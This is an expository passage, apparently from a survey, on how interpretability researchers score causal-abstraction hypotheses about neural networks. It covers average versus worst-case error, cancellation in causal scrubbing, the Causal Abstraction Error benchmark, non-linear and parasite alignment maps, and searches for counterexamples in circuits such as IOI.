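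One false hypothesis about the digit adder is that the site alone carries S. For the reference input (9, 9, 4), the site's activation must come from an input with a + b = 18. Only inputs that begin with two nines qualify, so the site holds 17. The bypass is unmapped, so its activation comes from a random input, and in 99% of cases it adds nothing. The output is then 21 instead of the correct 22. For a reference input such as (1, 2, 3), the site correctly holds 3, but in 1% of cases the random input makes the bypass add an unwanted 1.

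Altogether, 1.98% of scrubbed runs are wrong by 1, the same failure rate as under single swaps. With squared error as the loss, the original loss is 0, the scrubbed loss is 0.0198 and the baseline loss is 49.5, so the loss recovered is 99.96%. This is higher than the false hypothesis's IIA of 98.02% only because an error of 1 is small compared with the errors that shuffled answers produce.

### Dilution and cancellation

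Both of those percentages are high because the failures are rare. Any average gives little weight to rare failures, since each failure contributes its size multiplied by its probability. Suppose a larger version of the adder takes numbers from 0 to 99 and has the same defect only when a and b are both 99. The failure rate would fall from 1.98% to about 0.02%, although a swap whose base has a and b both equal to 99 would be even more likely to fail than a swap with a defective base was before.

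Errors can cancel only if they go in opposite directions. In the digit adder, the output after a swap is 1 too low in 0.99% of cases and 1 too high in another 0.99%. The network's average output therefore equals the algorithm's average prediction, and a score that compared these two averages would show no error. IIA counts each failed swap separately, so the failures cannot cancel.

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so if a network makes mistakes, scrubbing can correct some of them while introducing others, and the changes in loss can cancel. This cannot happen with the digit adder, which has zero loss on every input, so scrubbing cannot lower its loss on any of them.

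The simplest example is a two-bit task in which the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. All four inputs are equally likely. The network has learned the task badly and always outputs the first bit. According to a false hypothesis, it outputs the second bit. The first bit would then be irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with a random bit, which the network outputs.

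| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Original loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, so comparing the averages gives no reason to reject the hypothesis. But the loss changes by 0.5 on every input, and the scrubbed output differs from the original half of the time.

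This network does no better than guessing, but cancellation can also occur in a network that has learned most of its task. Suppose the task is to add three digits and a fourth number, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The network computes the sum correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. A false hypothesis claims that the network ignores the fourth number. In a quarter of scrubbed runs, −1 replaces +1, which lowers the output by 2 and happens to make it correct. In another quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half, the fourth number stays the same and so does the error. The average is

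$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot 2=2,$$

exactly as before. With a baseline of about 6, the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

The exact cancellation depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the original loss is 4 and the scrubbed loss is (0 + 16 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6. The baseline is 55.5, so the hypothesis recovers about 96%. The failure now lowers the score, but many researchers would still accept the hypothesis at 96%.

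Comparing the two losses on each input before averaging would expose both false hypotheses. The average absolute change in loss is 0.5 for the two-bit network and 1 for the network that adds 2. This comparison can still miss a change in output, because a network whose output goes from 2 too high to 2 too low has the same loss as before. Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs directly detects that change.

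Comparing average losses can still be reasonable. A researcher may want to know why a model does well on a test set, perhaps to predict whether it will do well elsewhere, and the fact to be explained is then itself an average. Trained networks also contain random interference between their components, and an explanation that omits it will have a higher KL divergence even if the interference does not affect how the model generalises. This argument works if the omitted effects are noise. In the example with the fourth number, the omitted effect is a systematic part of the computation, and the average loss cannot distinguish it from noise.

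Causal scrubbing can also accept a misleading hypothesis for a reason unrelated to averaging. For example, a network might compute whether 1/x is less than 1/y for digits from 1 to 9, while a hypothesis describes the computation as the single step "x is greater than y". The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so every permitted swap preserves the network's answer, and the hypothesis would pass even if the score used the maximum error instead of the average. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the network compares x and y directly. Testing that conclusion requires a more detailed hypothesis that maps the steps inside the comparison.

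### From an average to a limit on the worst case

An average of non-negative disagreements does limit how common large errors can be. Tests with an error of at least β contribute at least β times their share to the average, and the other tests cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

$$P\big(e\ge\beta\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[e]}{\beta},$$

which is Markov's inequality. If a circuit's average KL divergence is 0.05, at most 10% of tests can have a divergence of 0.5 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a divergence of 2 or more. The inequality does not limit how large the divergence is on those tests.

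To limit the largest error, one also needs to know how rare a test can be. The previous section's limit on the error of a single test is loosest for the rarest test, which gives

$$\max e\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[e]}{p_{\min}},$$

where p_min is the probability of the least likely test. The digit adder has 10⁶ equally likely pairs of base and source, so p_min is 10⁻⁶. A single failed pair would reduce the accuracy to 1 − 10⁻⁶. Only a higher accuracy rules out every failure, and since accuracy changes in steps of 10⁻⁶, it has to be exactly 100%. It must also be the accuracy over all the pairs. A perfect score on a sample is compatible with failures among the untested pairs.

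An accuracy of 99.9% allows 1,000 failed pairs. Each base input occurs in exactly 1,000 pairs, so the hypothesis could be wrong under every swap for one input and right for all the others. A language model has far more possible inputs, which makes p_min so small that the bound on the maximum is useless in practice.

If the network is used on a different distribution of inputs from the one tested, and no test becomes more than R times as probable, the expected error grows by a factor of at most R. In the digit adder, the earlier shift to inputs that begin with two nines half the time makes each failing pair 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 25.25 times as probable, so the failure rate grows by the same factor. The bound on the maximum is the extreme case, in which the new distribution puts all its probability on the worst test.

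### A bound on disagreement from logit distortion

The conversions so far keep the same measure of error. Asiaee proves a bound that connects the average change in a classifier's logits to how often its top answer changes. The hypothesis here is a smaller network, made by replacing some hidden units with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining units. The remaining units are the hypothesis's variables, and an interchange intervention swaps their activations in both networks.

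Let m be the original network's margin after a swap, meaning the gap between its highest and second-highest logits. Let D₂ be the expected squared distance between the two networks' logit vectors after the same swap. Suppose no logit differs between the networks by more than ε. The gap between any two logits can then differ by at most 2ε, so if the margin exceeds 2ε, both networks give the same answer. A disagreement therefore requires either a margin of at most 2ε or a logit that differs by more than ε. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance, limits the probability of such a difference to D₂/ε². Adding the two probabilities gives

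$$\mathrm{IIA}\;\ge\;1-P(m\le 2\epsilon)-\frac{D_2}{\epsilon^2}\quad\text{for every }\epsilon>0.$$

If the margin is never below γ, this becomes IIA ≥ 1 − 4D₂/γ².

One can choose the ε that gives the best bound. In an invented example, D₂ is 0.04 and the margin is at most 1 in 1% of tests, at most 2 in 3%, and at most 4 in 10%. The bound is 1 − 0.01 − 0.16 = 83% with ε = 0.5, 93% with ε = 1, and 89% with ε = 2. A small ε excludes few tests for narrow margins but makes the term D₂/ε² large, and a large ε does the reverse. If many tests have margins close to zero, no choice of ε helps, because even a tiny change in the logits can change the answer.

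The bound limits the share of swaps on which the networks disagree, under the same distribution that defines D₂. It does not guarantee agreement on any particular swap, and the rate of agreement it guarantees is below 100% unless D₂ is zero. In practice, researchers have to estimate D₂ and the distribution of margins from samples.

Asiaee measured IIA directly on 2,000 random swaps in each trial. For a small image classifier, the best of the compared methods had an average IIA of 86% when it kept three quarters of the units in one layer, 68% when it kept half, and 48% when it kept a quarter. The paper doesn't give values of the bound for these networks, so readers can't tell how close the bound is to the measured accuracy.

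### The Causal Abstraction Error benchmark

Researchers can also judge a score by applying it to hypotheses that they already know to be right or wrong. Méloux and colleagues did this for over thirty scores on ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations:

- **Physics:** a gas of interacting particles, heat flow in one and two dimensions, and a model of magnetism.
- **Biology:** a population of predators and prey, and a network of genes that regulate one another.
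- **Computing:** a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers.

For each system, they also made invalid versions by altering the explanation, the map or the system itself. In the processor, for instance, they held one register bit at 0. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and required valid explanations to score at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15.

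Some scores compare only ordinary outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, and others measure the information in internal states. None of these separated valid from invalid explanations reliably. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, including a new one, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In its top-down version, the CAE draws a high-level intervention j, a low-level intervention i that realises it, and a context u, and averages the disagreement:

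$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow}=\mathbb{E}_{j}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\mid j}\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[e(u,i)\big].$$

This rule is in the last row of the earlier table of four scores. To draw j, the method picks how many variables to set, then which ones, then a value for each, all uniformly at random. The bottom-up version starts with a random low-level intervention and translates it to the high level.

The CAE also tests unmapped components by overwriting them with random values in some of the draws, while leaving the high-level model unchanged. If this changes the result, the error increases. Six small constructed systems show how much this test adds. Each has a valid hypothesis and an invalid one that is hard to detect, and a score passes if its values for the two differ significantly over 100 runs.

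| Flaw in the invalid case | IIA | CAE without tests of unmapped components | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the final number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| A backup path runs through two unmapped variables | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate variable has wrong values, and the next step compensates | missed | detected | detected |
| The hypothesis gives an intermediate variable an effect that it lacks | detected | detected | detected |
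| The hypothesis uses a wrong threshold, which matters only for a value that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| The hypothesis omits an intermediate variable's effect on the output | missed | detected | detected |

The backup path shows why the random values matter. The output is 1 if the mapped variable m is 1, or if exactly one of the unmapped variables a and b is 1. In ordinary operation a and b are always equal, so the output equals m. Only an intervention that sets a and b independently can activate the path.

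The results for IIA are less clear than the table suggests. In the third row, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the hypothesis is that it computes 3x, then multiplies by ⅔ and adds 3. A swap gives the same output under either description. The hypothesis is false only because the map equates its variable with m, and it would be exactly true if the map multiplied m by 1.5. IIA never translates values, so it cannot detect the difference.

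The last two rows seem inconsistent with the definition of an interchange intervention. Swaps use values that the system produces on real inputs, so they should miss an error at a value that no input produces. In the sixth system, a swap at the intermediate variable changes the system's output but not the hypothesis's prediction, so IIA should detect the flaw. Méloux and colleagues explain neither result, and both may depend on how they implemented the score.

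The evidence for testing unmapped components comes mainly from the first two constructed systems. In most of the ten larger systems, every variable is either mapped or classed as internal to the mapped computation, so there is nothing to overwrite and the two forms of the CAE coincide. An appendix lists only the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but another passage describes the logic circuit as having no unmapped variables either. For the wrong threshold, the extra test raised the error of the valid hypothesis and made the invalid one harder to distinguish from it.

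For most systems, the CAE needed only about 30 random interventions to separate valid from invalid explanations almost every time, because the invalid explanations fail often. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. Méloux and colleagues also compiled transformers that rank between 2 and 15 numbers, and tested a hypothesis that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. With ℓ numbers, this happens once in ℓ inputs, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. They conclude that an error on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions to detect, however deep or wide the network is. On the digit adder, 30 random swaps would include no failure about 55% of the time.

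The definition of the CAE allows other ways to combine the errors, including a supremum, but every experiment in the benchmark uses the mean. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether a maximum would have detected more invalid explanations, or rejected valid ones because of occasional large errors in noisy systems. The results do show that the intervention distribution matters. When the rule in the gene network hypothesis was reversed, top-down sampling gave a higher error than bottom-up sampling because it set the high-level variable directly to the values that expose the mistake. The two versions are zero for exactly the same hypotheses, but they can differ considerably for a wrong hypothesis.

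### Why researchers report averages

Méloux and colleagues chose the mean because the average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole distribution. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, which may be far higher.

Averages are also convenient to optimise. DAS, for example, makes many small adjustments, each of which reduces the error on a batch of swaps. Every swap in the batch influences the adjustment when the errors are averaged, whereas only the worst swap does when the maximum is used, and the worst swap may change from one adjustment to the next.

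Finally, averages are useful for comparing imperfect hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the site in the digit adder stores b + c, and that the network then adds a. It predicts the output correctly on about 7% of swaps, compared with 98.02% for the hypothesis that the site stores a + b. If the error is 1 when the outputs disagree and 0 when they agree, both hypotheses have a worst-case error of 1, so worst-case error can't be used to tell which is better.

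Averages can track gradual change in the same way. In the simulated gas, the CAE of the ideal gas law was about 0.02 at low density, where the law should hold, and rose steadily as the particles got closer together and interacted more. The error of the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction, stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. At still higher densities, both explanations failed, with errors close to 1.

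## Choosing the inputs and interventions a worst-case test covers

Unlike an average error, a worst-case error can be determined by a single test, and adding tests can never lower it. One unusual intervention can therefore refute a hypothesis that holds on every other test, while a false hypothesis can pass if the tests omit an input on which it fails. Researchers who report a worst-case error have to say which tests it covers, and they disagree about which tests are fair.

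### Objections to testing everything

An abstraction can leave out some low-level states on purpose, such as the room with one superheated corner in the thermostat example from Beckers and colleagues. A prediction about the effects of a 70°F room would fail in such a room, but few people would count that against the prediction. Similarly, people often take the ideal gas law to describe only gases in equilibrium. Some interventions may not make sense at the high level. The law ties temperature, pressure and volume together, so Beckers and colleagues doubt that changing the temperature while keeping the other two constant is meaningful.

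The neural network counterpart of the superheated corner is an off-distribution activation, a pattern that the network does not produce on real inputs. Training shapes how later layers respond to the patterns they normally receive, but it does not control how they respond to other patterns. If an experimenter creates such a pattern and the output differs from what the hypothesis predicts, the difference may have nothing to do with how the network normally works.

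Interchange interventions can still have this problem because a swap can combine values that never occur together, even though each value comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source is at (r, 0) and the base is at (0, r). Swapping only the first neuron's value gives (r, r), which is r√2 ≈ 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. If one tests every pair, some swap will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes. Random swaps may seldom produce these outside points, but a worst-case search covers them all.

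Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in practice for three common methods, including a version of DAS. All three produced altered activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves. Some experiments go much further and multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues stress that such differences do not by themselves invalidate a method's conclusions.

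A hypothesis may also concern only one task. For example, a large error on a recipe or computer code would not count against the IOI circuit.

### Reasons to include rare and unnatural tests

A rare failure matters if someone relies on the hypothesis in every case. Suppose a hypothesis leads an engineer to conclude that a network never uses a certain piece of information. A single input on which the network does use it refutes that conclusion, however unusual the input. People can also choose inputs deliberately, so an input that is rare in the test data may be common in use.

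Unnatural activations can reveal connections that a hypothesis omits. Suppose a researcher tests the original hypothesis about the digit adder only on inputs that do not begin with two nines. The bypass is 0 on all of them, so every swap succeeds. If the researcher then sets the bypass to 1, a value it never has on the tested inputs, the output for (1, 2, 3) changes from 6 to 7. This change reveals the path that causes the failures on inputs that begin with two nines. In the Causal Abstraction Error benchmark, random changes to unmapped components exposed a backup path in the same way.

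Now suppose that no input could activate the bypass. Setting it to 1 would still change the output from 6 to 7, but the path would never affect what the network does without intervention. Because the intervention gives the same result in both networks, it can't show whether the path matters. The researcher has to find out whether some input activates it.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural activation harmless if the rest of the network ignores what is unnatural about it. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then

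$$W(h+v)=Wh+Wv=Wh,$$

so the change has no effect on that layer's result. They call an unnatural activation pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which may produce the predicted answer in a way that the network never normally uses. The distinction depends on the claim. The change v is harmless to a claim about the whole multiplication but can mislead someone who studies the contribution of a single weight.

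Researchers might hope to exclude pernicious cases by rejecting activations that are far from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this idea by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x)=\max\big(0,\;u\cdot z(x)-b\big),$$

where z(x) is the input to a later layer and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · z(x) on any of their prompts. The units are therefore silent on all the prompts, but an intervention can activate them. When an intervention produced the predicted answer, Liu and Chen switched the units off and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

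They ran about 1.4 million interventions and scored each measure of distance by how well it separated these misleading successes from genuine ones, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones, so a distance limit would have removed the wrong tests.

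Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (Pythia is a family of openly available language models), at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. Because the test detects unnatural combinations poorly, hidden pathways that use them may be more common than this figure suggests.

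### Four ways to fix the set

A researcher can list the allowed interventions, use only interchange interventions, fix an intervention distribution, or consider every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. The table compares the results for the original hypothesis about the digit adder.

| Set of tests | What it rules out | Result for the digit adder |
|---|---|---|
| A declared list | Everything that is not on the list | Error of 1, or 0 if the list omits the bypass and all inputs with a = b = 9 |
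| All interchange interventions at the site | Values that no input produces there, and changes to the bypass alone | Error of 1 |
| A fixed distribution of swaps | Tests with probability zero; rare tests count for little | Failure rate of 1.98% |
| All input distributions within a given distance | Distributions that are further away | Failure rate of 5.82% at distance 0.14, and 50% at distance 3.6 |

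A declared list lets researchers exclude interventions that are impossible or of no interest. It also lets them exclude interventions on which the hypothesis fails, so a list written before the tests provides better evidence than one revised afterwards. Interchange interventions require fewer decisions, but researchers still have to choose the inputs. A fixed distribution requires probabilities, and the result may be of little use for a population with different probabilities.

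The last row uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a fraction p of the probability by a distance D gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of √p × D. A limit of 2 therefore allows moving all of the probability by 2, or 1% of it by 20. Extreme inputs are still allowed, but the further away they are, the less probability they can receive.

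For the digit adder, the most efficient way to make failures more common is to change inputs that begin with 8, 9 or 9, 8 into inputs that begin with two nines. These make up 2% of all inputs and each has to move by 1, so the input distribution moves a distance of √0.02 ≈ 0.14. Inputs with a = b = 9 then make up 3% of the total, and the failure rate is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.82%. At a distance of about 3.6, they can make up half of the total, and the failure rate reaches 50%. A greater distance doesn't raise the rate further as long as bases and sources come independently from the same distribution.

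### Learning an abstraction for the worst distribution

Felekis and colleagues use sets of this kind to learn an abstraction. They take the state map to be a matrix T and look for the one whose average error over interventions is smallest under the worst permitted distribution of contexts:

$$\min_{T}\;\;\sup_{\rho\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\big[e_T(\rho,i)\big].$$

Here ρ̂ is the distribution of contexts in the data for both the low-level and high-level models, and the ball B_ε(ρ̂) contains every distribution within radius ε of it. The intervention i comes from a fixed distribution q, and e_T(ρ, i) is the distance between the high-level distributions that the two routes produce. The algorithm alternates between finding the distribution in the ball on which the current T performs worst and adjusting T to reduce the error under that distribution. When ε = 0, this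 is ordinary learning from one distribution. As ε grows, the method comes closer to requiring that the abstraction hold under every distribution.

The guarantees concern the size of the ball. If the contexts follow normal distributions, the true distribution lies in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ when

$$\varepsilon^2\;\ge\;\frac{r_\ell^2}{N_\ell}+\frac{r_h^2}{N_h},\qquad r_\ell=\log\frac{c_\ell}{\eta_\ell},\quad r_h=\log\frac{c_h}{\eta_h}.$$

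N_ℓ and N_h are the numbers of samples from the two models, η_ℓ and η_h are the permitted chances of missing each model's true distribution, and 1 − δ = (1 − η_ℓ)(1 − η_h). The constants c_ℓ and c_h depend on the true distributions. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the required radius. Without the assumption of normal distributions, the radius shrinks far more slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/d) for d > 2 variables. Halving it then takes 64 times as much data for six variables and about a million times as much for twenty.

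If the ball contains the true distribution, the expected error under that distribution is at most the worst expected error in the ball. The search must find the worst distribution to give this bound, and the bound does not limit the error on any single intervention, because the error is still an average over q.

Felekis and colleagues tested the method on two small linear models of lung cancer, one with three variables reduced to two and one with six reduced to three. The table gives average errors for normally distributed contexts, first on clean test data and then on data with added noise.

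| Radius used in learning | Small model, clean | Small model, noisy | Larger model, clean | Larger model, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| 0.11 (from the theory) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

Larger radii gave somewhat lower accuracy on clean data and much lower error on noisy data. The radius from the theory, 0.11, did worse than a radius of 0, which adds no robustness, in three of the four columns. The theoretical radius is chosen to cover the uncertainty from a limited sample, and the noise in the test was a much larger change. That explains why 0.11 gave little protection, but not why it did worse than 0. A researcher who wants protection against a real shift therefore has to decide how large a shift to expect, which can't be determined from the sample alone.

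No one has yet shown that the method works for neural networks. It requires linear abstractions, a known causal graph and a known map between interventions. In these experiments, Felekis and colleagues also knew the models' equations. A language model's layers are not linear, and its inputs have far more than six dimensions.

### Perfect agreement from an unrestricted map

Passing every test in a fair set does not necessarily support the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for input-restricted interventions, which set a variable to a value it takes on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Ordinary interchange interventions are the simplest example.

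Their result depends on the alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter applies φ to the activations for the base and source, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and applies φ⁻¹ to get activations that the network can use. In standard DAS, φ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, the network agrees with any algorithm for its task under every input-restricted intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

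- The inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation pattern that leads to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second is almost certain to hold for a randomly initialized transformer, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

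A network that adds three digits, a, b and c, shows how such a map could work. Suppose we hypothesize, falsely, that the network adds b and c first. Because the activations identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table that gives each input's activations two new coordinates, b + c and a. These are 5 and 1 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 3 and 4 for the source (4, 1, 2). Replacing the base's b + c with the source's gives the coordinates 3 and 1, so the hypothesized algorithm predicts 4. The map φ⁻¹ then only has to send these coordinates to an activation pattern on which the network outputs 4. The network never has to add b and c, because the map does. The worst-case error over all these swaps is zero, so even an exhaustive search would find no counterexample.

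The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, first on a small network that decides whether two pairs match in the same way. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested, which suggests that the relevant variables are no longer there. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA for those algorithms was close to 100% in every layer. The non-linear map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. It reached no more than about 50% for the third algorithm, which copies the first input, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small.

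They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. Their algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. A random model does not satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem does not cover. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but its IIA with the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start.

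These scores come from test sentences that Sutter and colleagues had not used to train the map. But IIA was low when the test sentences also contained new names. A wider set of inputs can therefore reveal failures in a map learned from examples, but not in the theorem's map, which already covers every input.

### Parasite features in linear maps

Restricting φ to linear functions rules out lookup tables. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can still create agreement by joining two directions that the network does not connect. A discriminative direction clearly separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Moving activations along a steering direction changes the output predictably. A parasite feature arises when the map uses the separation along the discriminative direction to move activations along the steering direction.

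Consider a network that adds two-digit numbers, and the hypothesis that it computes whether the units digits produce a carry. Suppose that D is +1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is not, but no later layer uses D. Suppose also that E is normally 0, that raising it above 1 adds 10 to the output, and that lowering it below −1 subtracts 10. An invertible linear map can use the coordinates p = D and q = E − D. If we swap only p, then q keeps its value from the base, and the new value of E is

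$$E_{\text{new}}=q_{\text{base}}+p_{\text{source}}=E_{\text{base}}+\big(D_{\text{source}}-D_{\text{base}}\big).$$

If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none, E becomes 0 + (−1 − 1) = −2 and the output falls to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. Swapping in the opposite direction makes E +2 and raises the output by 10. When both sums have a carry or neither does, the swap changes nothing. The hypothesis therefore passes every swap, even though the network never uses D.

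Sutter and colleagues prove a general version for a property with two values. The map has to magnify the separation between the two groups enough to push any activation past the steering threshold. The same magnification enlarges the differences within each group, and these must stay too small to change the output. Let each group lie at least δ from zero along the discriminative direction, with a spread of at most s. Let θ be the steering threshold, m the furthest that natural activations lie along the steering direction, and g their smallest distance from a threshold. The condition is

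$$\frac{g}{s}>\frac{m+\theta}{2\delta}.$$

Tight, well-separated groups satisfy it easily. Under stricter conditions, Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, so standard DAS is not immune.

The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. One tested a nonsensical rule for the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Swaps changed the verb as the rule predicts. Checking the model's ordinary output is a simpler test, and it refutes the rule because the model does not normally write "the woman are". Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a hypothesis can pass every swap only if it also predicts the network's ordinary answers.

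The carry is a more serious case because the hypothesis does predict the ordinary answers, and researchers had already proposed the carry as a plausible step in the computation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in the model, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find one. Sutter and colleagues then moved activations across the whole plane defined by the map's two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the output changed along the other diagonal. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, each group of inputs lay in the region that produces that group's output.

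Removing the plane from the activations reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% (± 0.13) on average. The model therefore hardly needs this plane to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The carry direction could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the connection comes from the map, not the model.

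Excluding off-distribution activations would not reliably prevent this, because a steering direction may also be active when the network runs normally. A swap can then produce an activation that the network also produces on other inputs.

### Restrictions on the map and their costs

The usual response to these results is to restrict the map, most often to rotations. This prevents the map from doing arbitrary computation, and in the IOI experiments IIA followed the model's own accuracy much more closely with linear maps than with complex ones. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. A linear map can miss a variable stored this way, so the failure of rotations to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B does not show that the model has no carry variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers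 no general rule for choosing between a simple map, which may miss a real variable, and a complex one, which may appear to find a variable the model does not have. It recommends deciding case by case.

Another reply is to keep the map but penalise unnatural activations while training it. Grant and colleagues did this for a language model with 7 billion parameters and reduced the difference from natural activations without losing accuracy. Their penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious differences. Liu and Chen found that DAS uses hidden pathways. In the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of its successes came mostly from planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine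 signal, it still produced false successes despite the penalty.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a successful swap spurious. According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap is misleading if it combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally dormant one that does. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions is not in itself a flaw. *Parasite Features* calls a swap spurious only if the two directions are causally independent in the network, but it defines independence informally. The informal definition is enough for gender and verb number in English, which are clearly unrelated. But the carry and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so deciding whether a swap is spurious in that case takes further evidence about the network,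 such as the effect of removing the plane the two directions span.

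## Searching for inputs and interventions that break a hypothesis

Once researchers have decided which tests to allow, they can search for the one on which the hypothesis has the largest error. The largest error they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Finding no counterexample proves little, because a longer or different search might find one.

Checking all million pairs of base and source for the digit adder finds all 19,800 failures. A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that raises the error most, can miss every one. Suppose the source is (4, 1, 2) and the search starts from the base (1, 2, 3). Changing one digit of this base gives 27 other bases, none of which begins with two nines, so no single change raises the error above 0. Step-by-step searches work only if the error starts to rise before they reach a failure.

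### Varying the base input

When there are few inputs, researchers can test every pair. Li and colleagues, for example, call two inputs consistent only if swaps between them give the predicted output for every variable of the algorithm. For language models, researchers can use the usual random sampling as a search by recording the largest error as well as the average.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this in 2024 for three published circuits. Besides the IOI circuit, they tested a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The third circuit belongs to a small four-layer model and handles docstrings, the notes that document a Python function. It has to name the next parameter that the note should describe. For each task they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs, and combined every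 clean input with every corrupted one. They then computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For IOI, the full model and the circuit diverged most on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model continues with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift is a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active when a romantic object appears.

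The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this, because they contain only six different clean sentences. Three of these involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other three involve a basketball. Three of the dataset's eight objects (ring, kiss and necklace) are romantic, so a few would appear in any short list. The whole sample supports the idea better, because the highest percentiles were especially bad for "kiss" and "necklace", although some other objects and places also did badly. Nobody has identified the components that are supposed to respond to romance.

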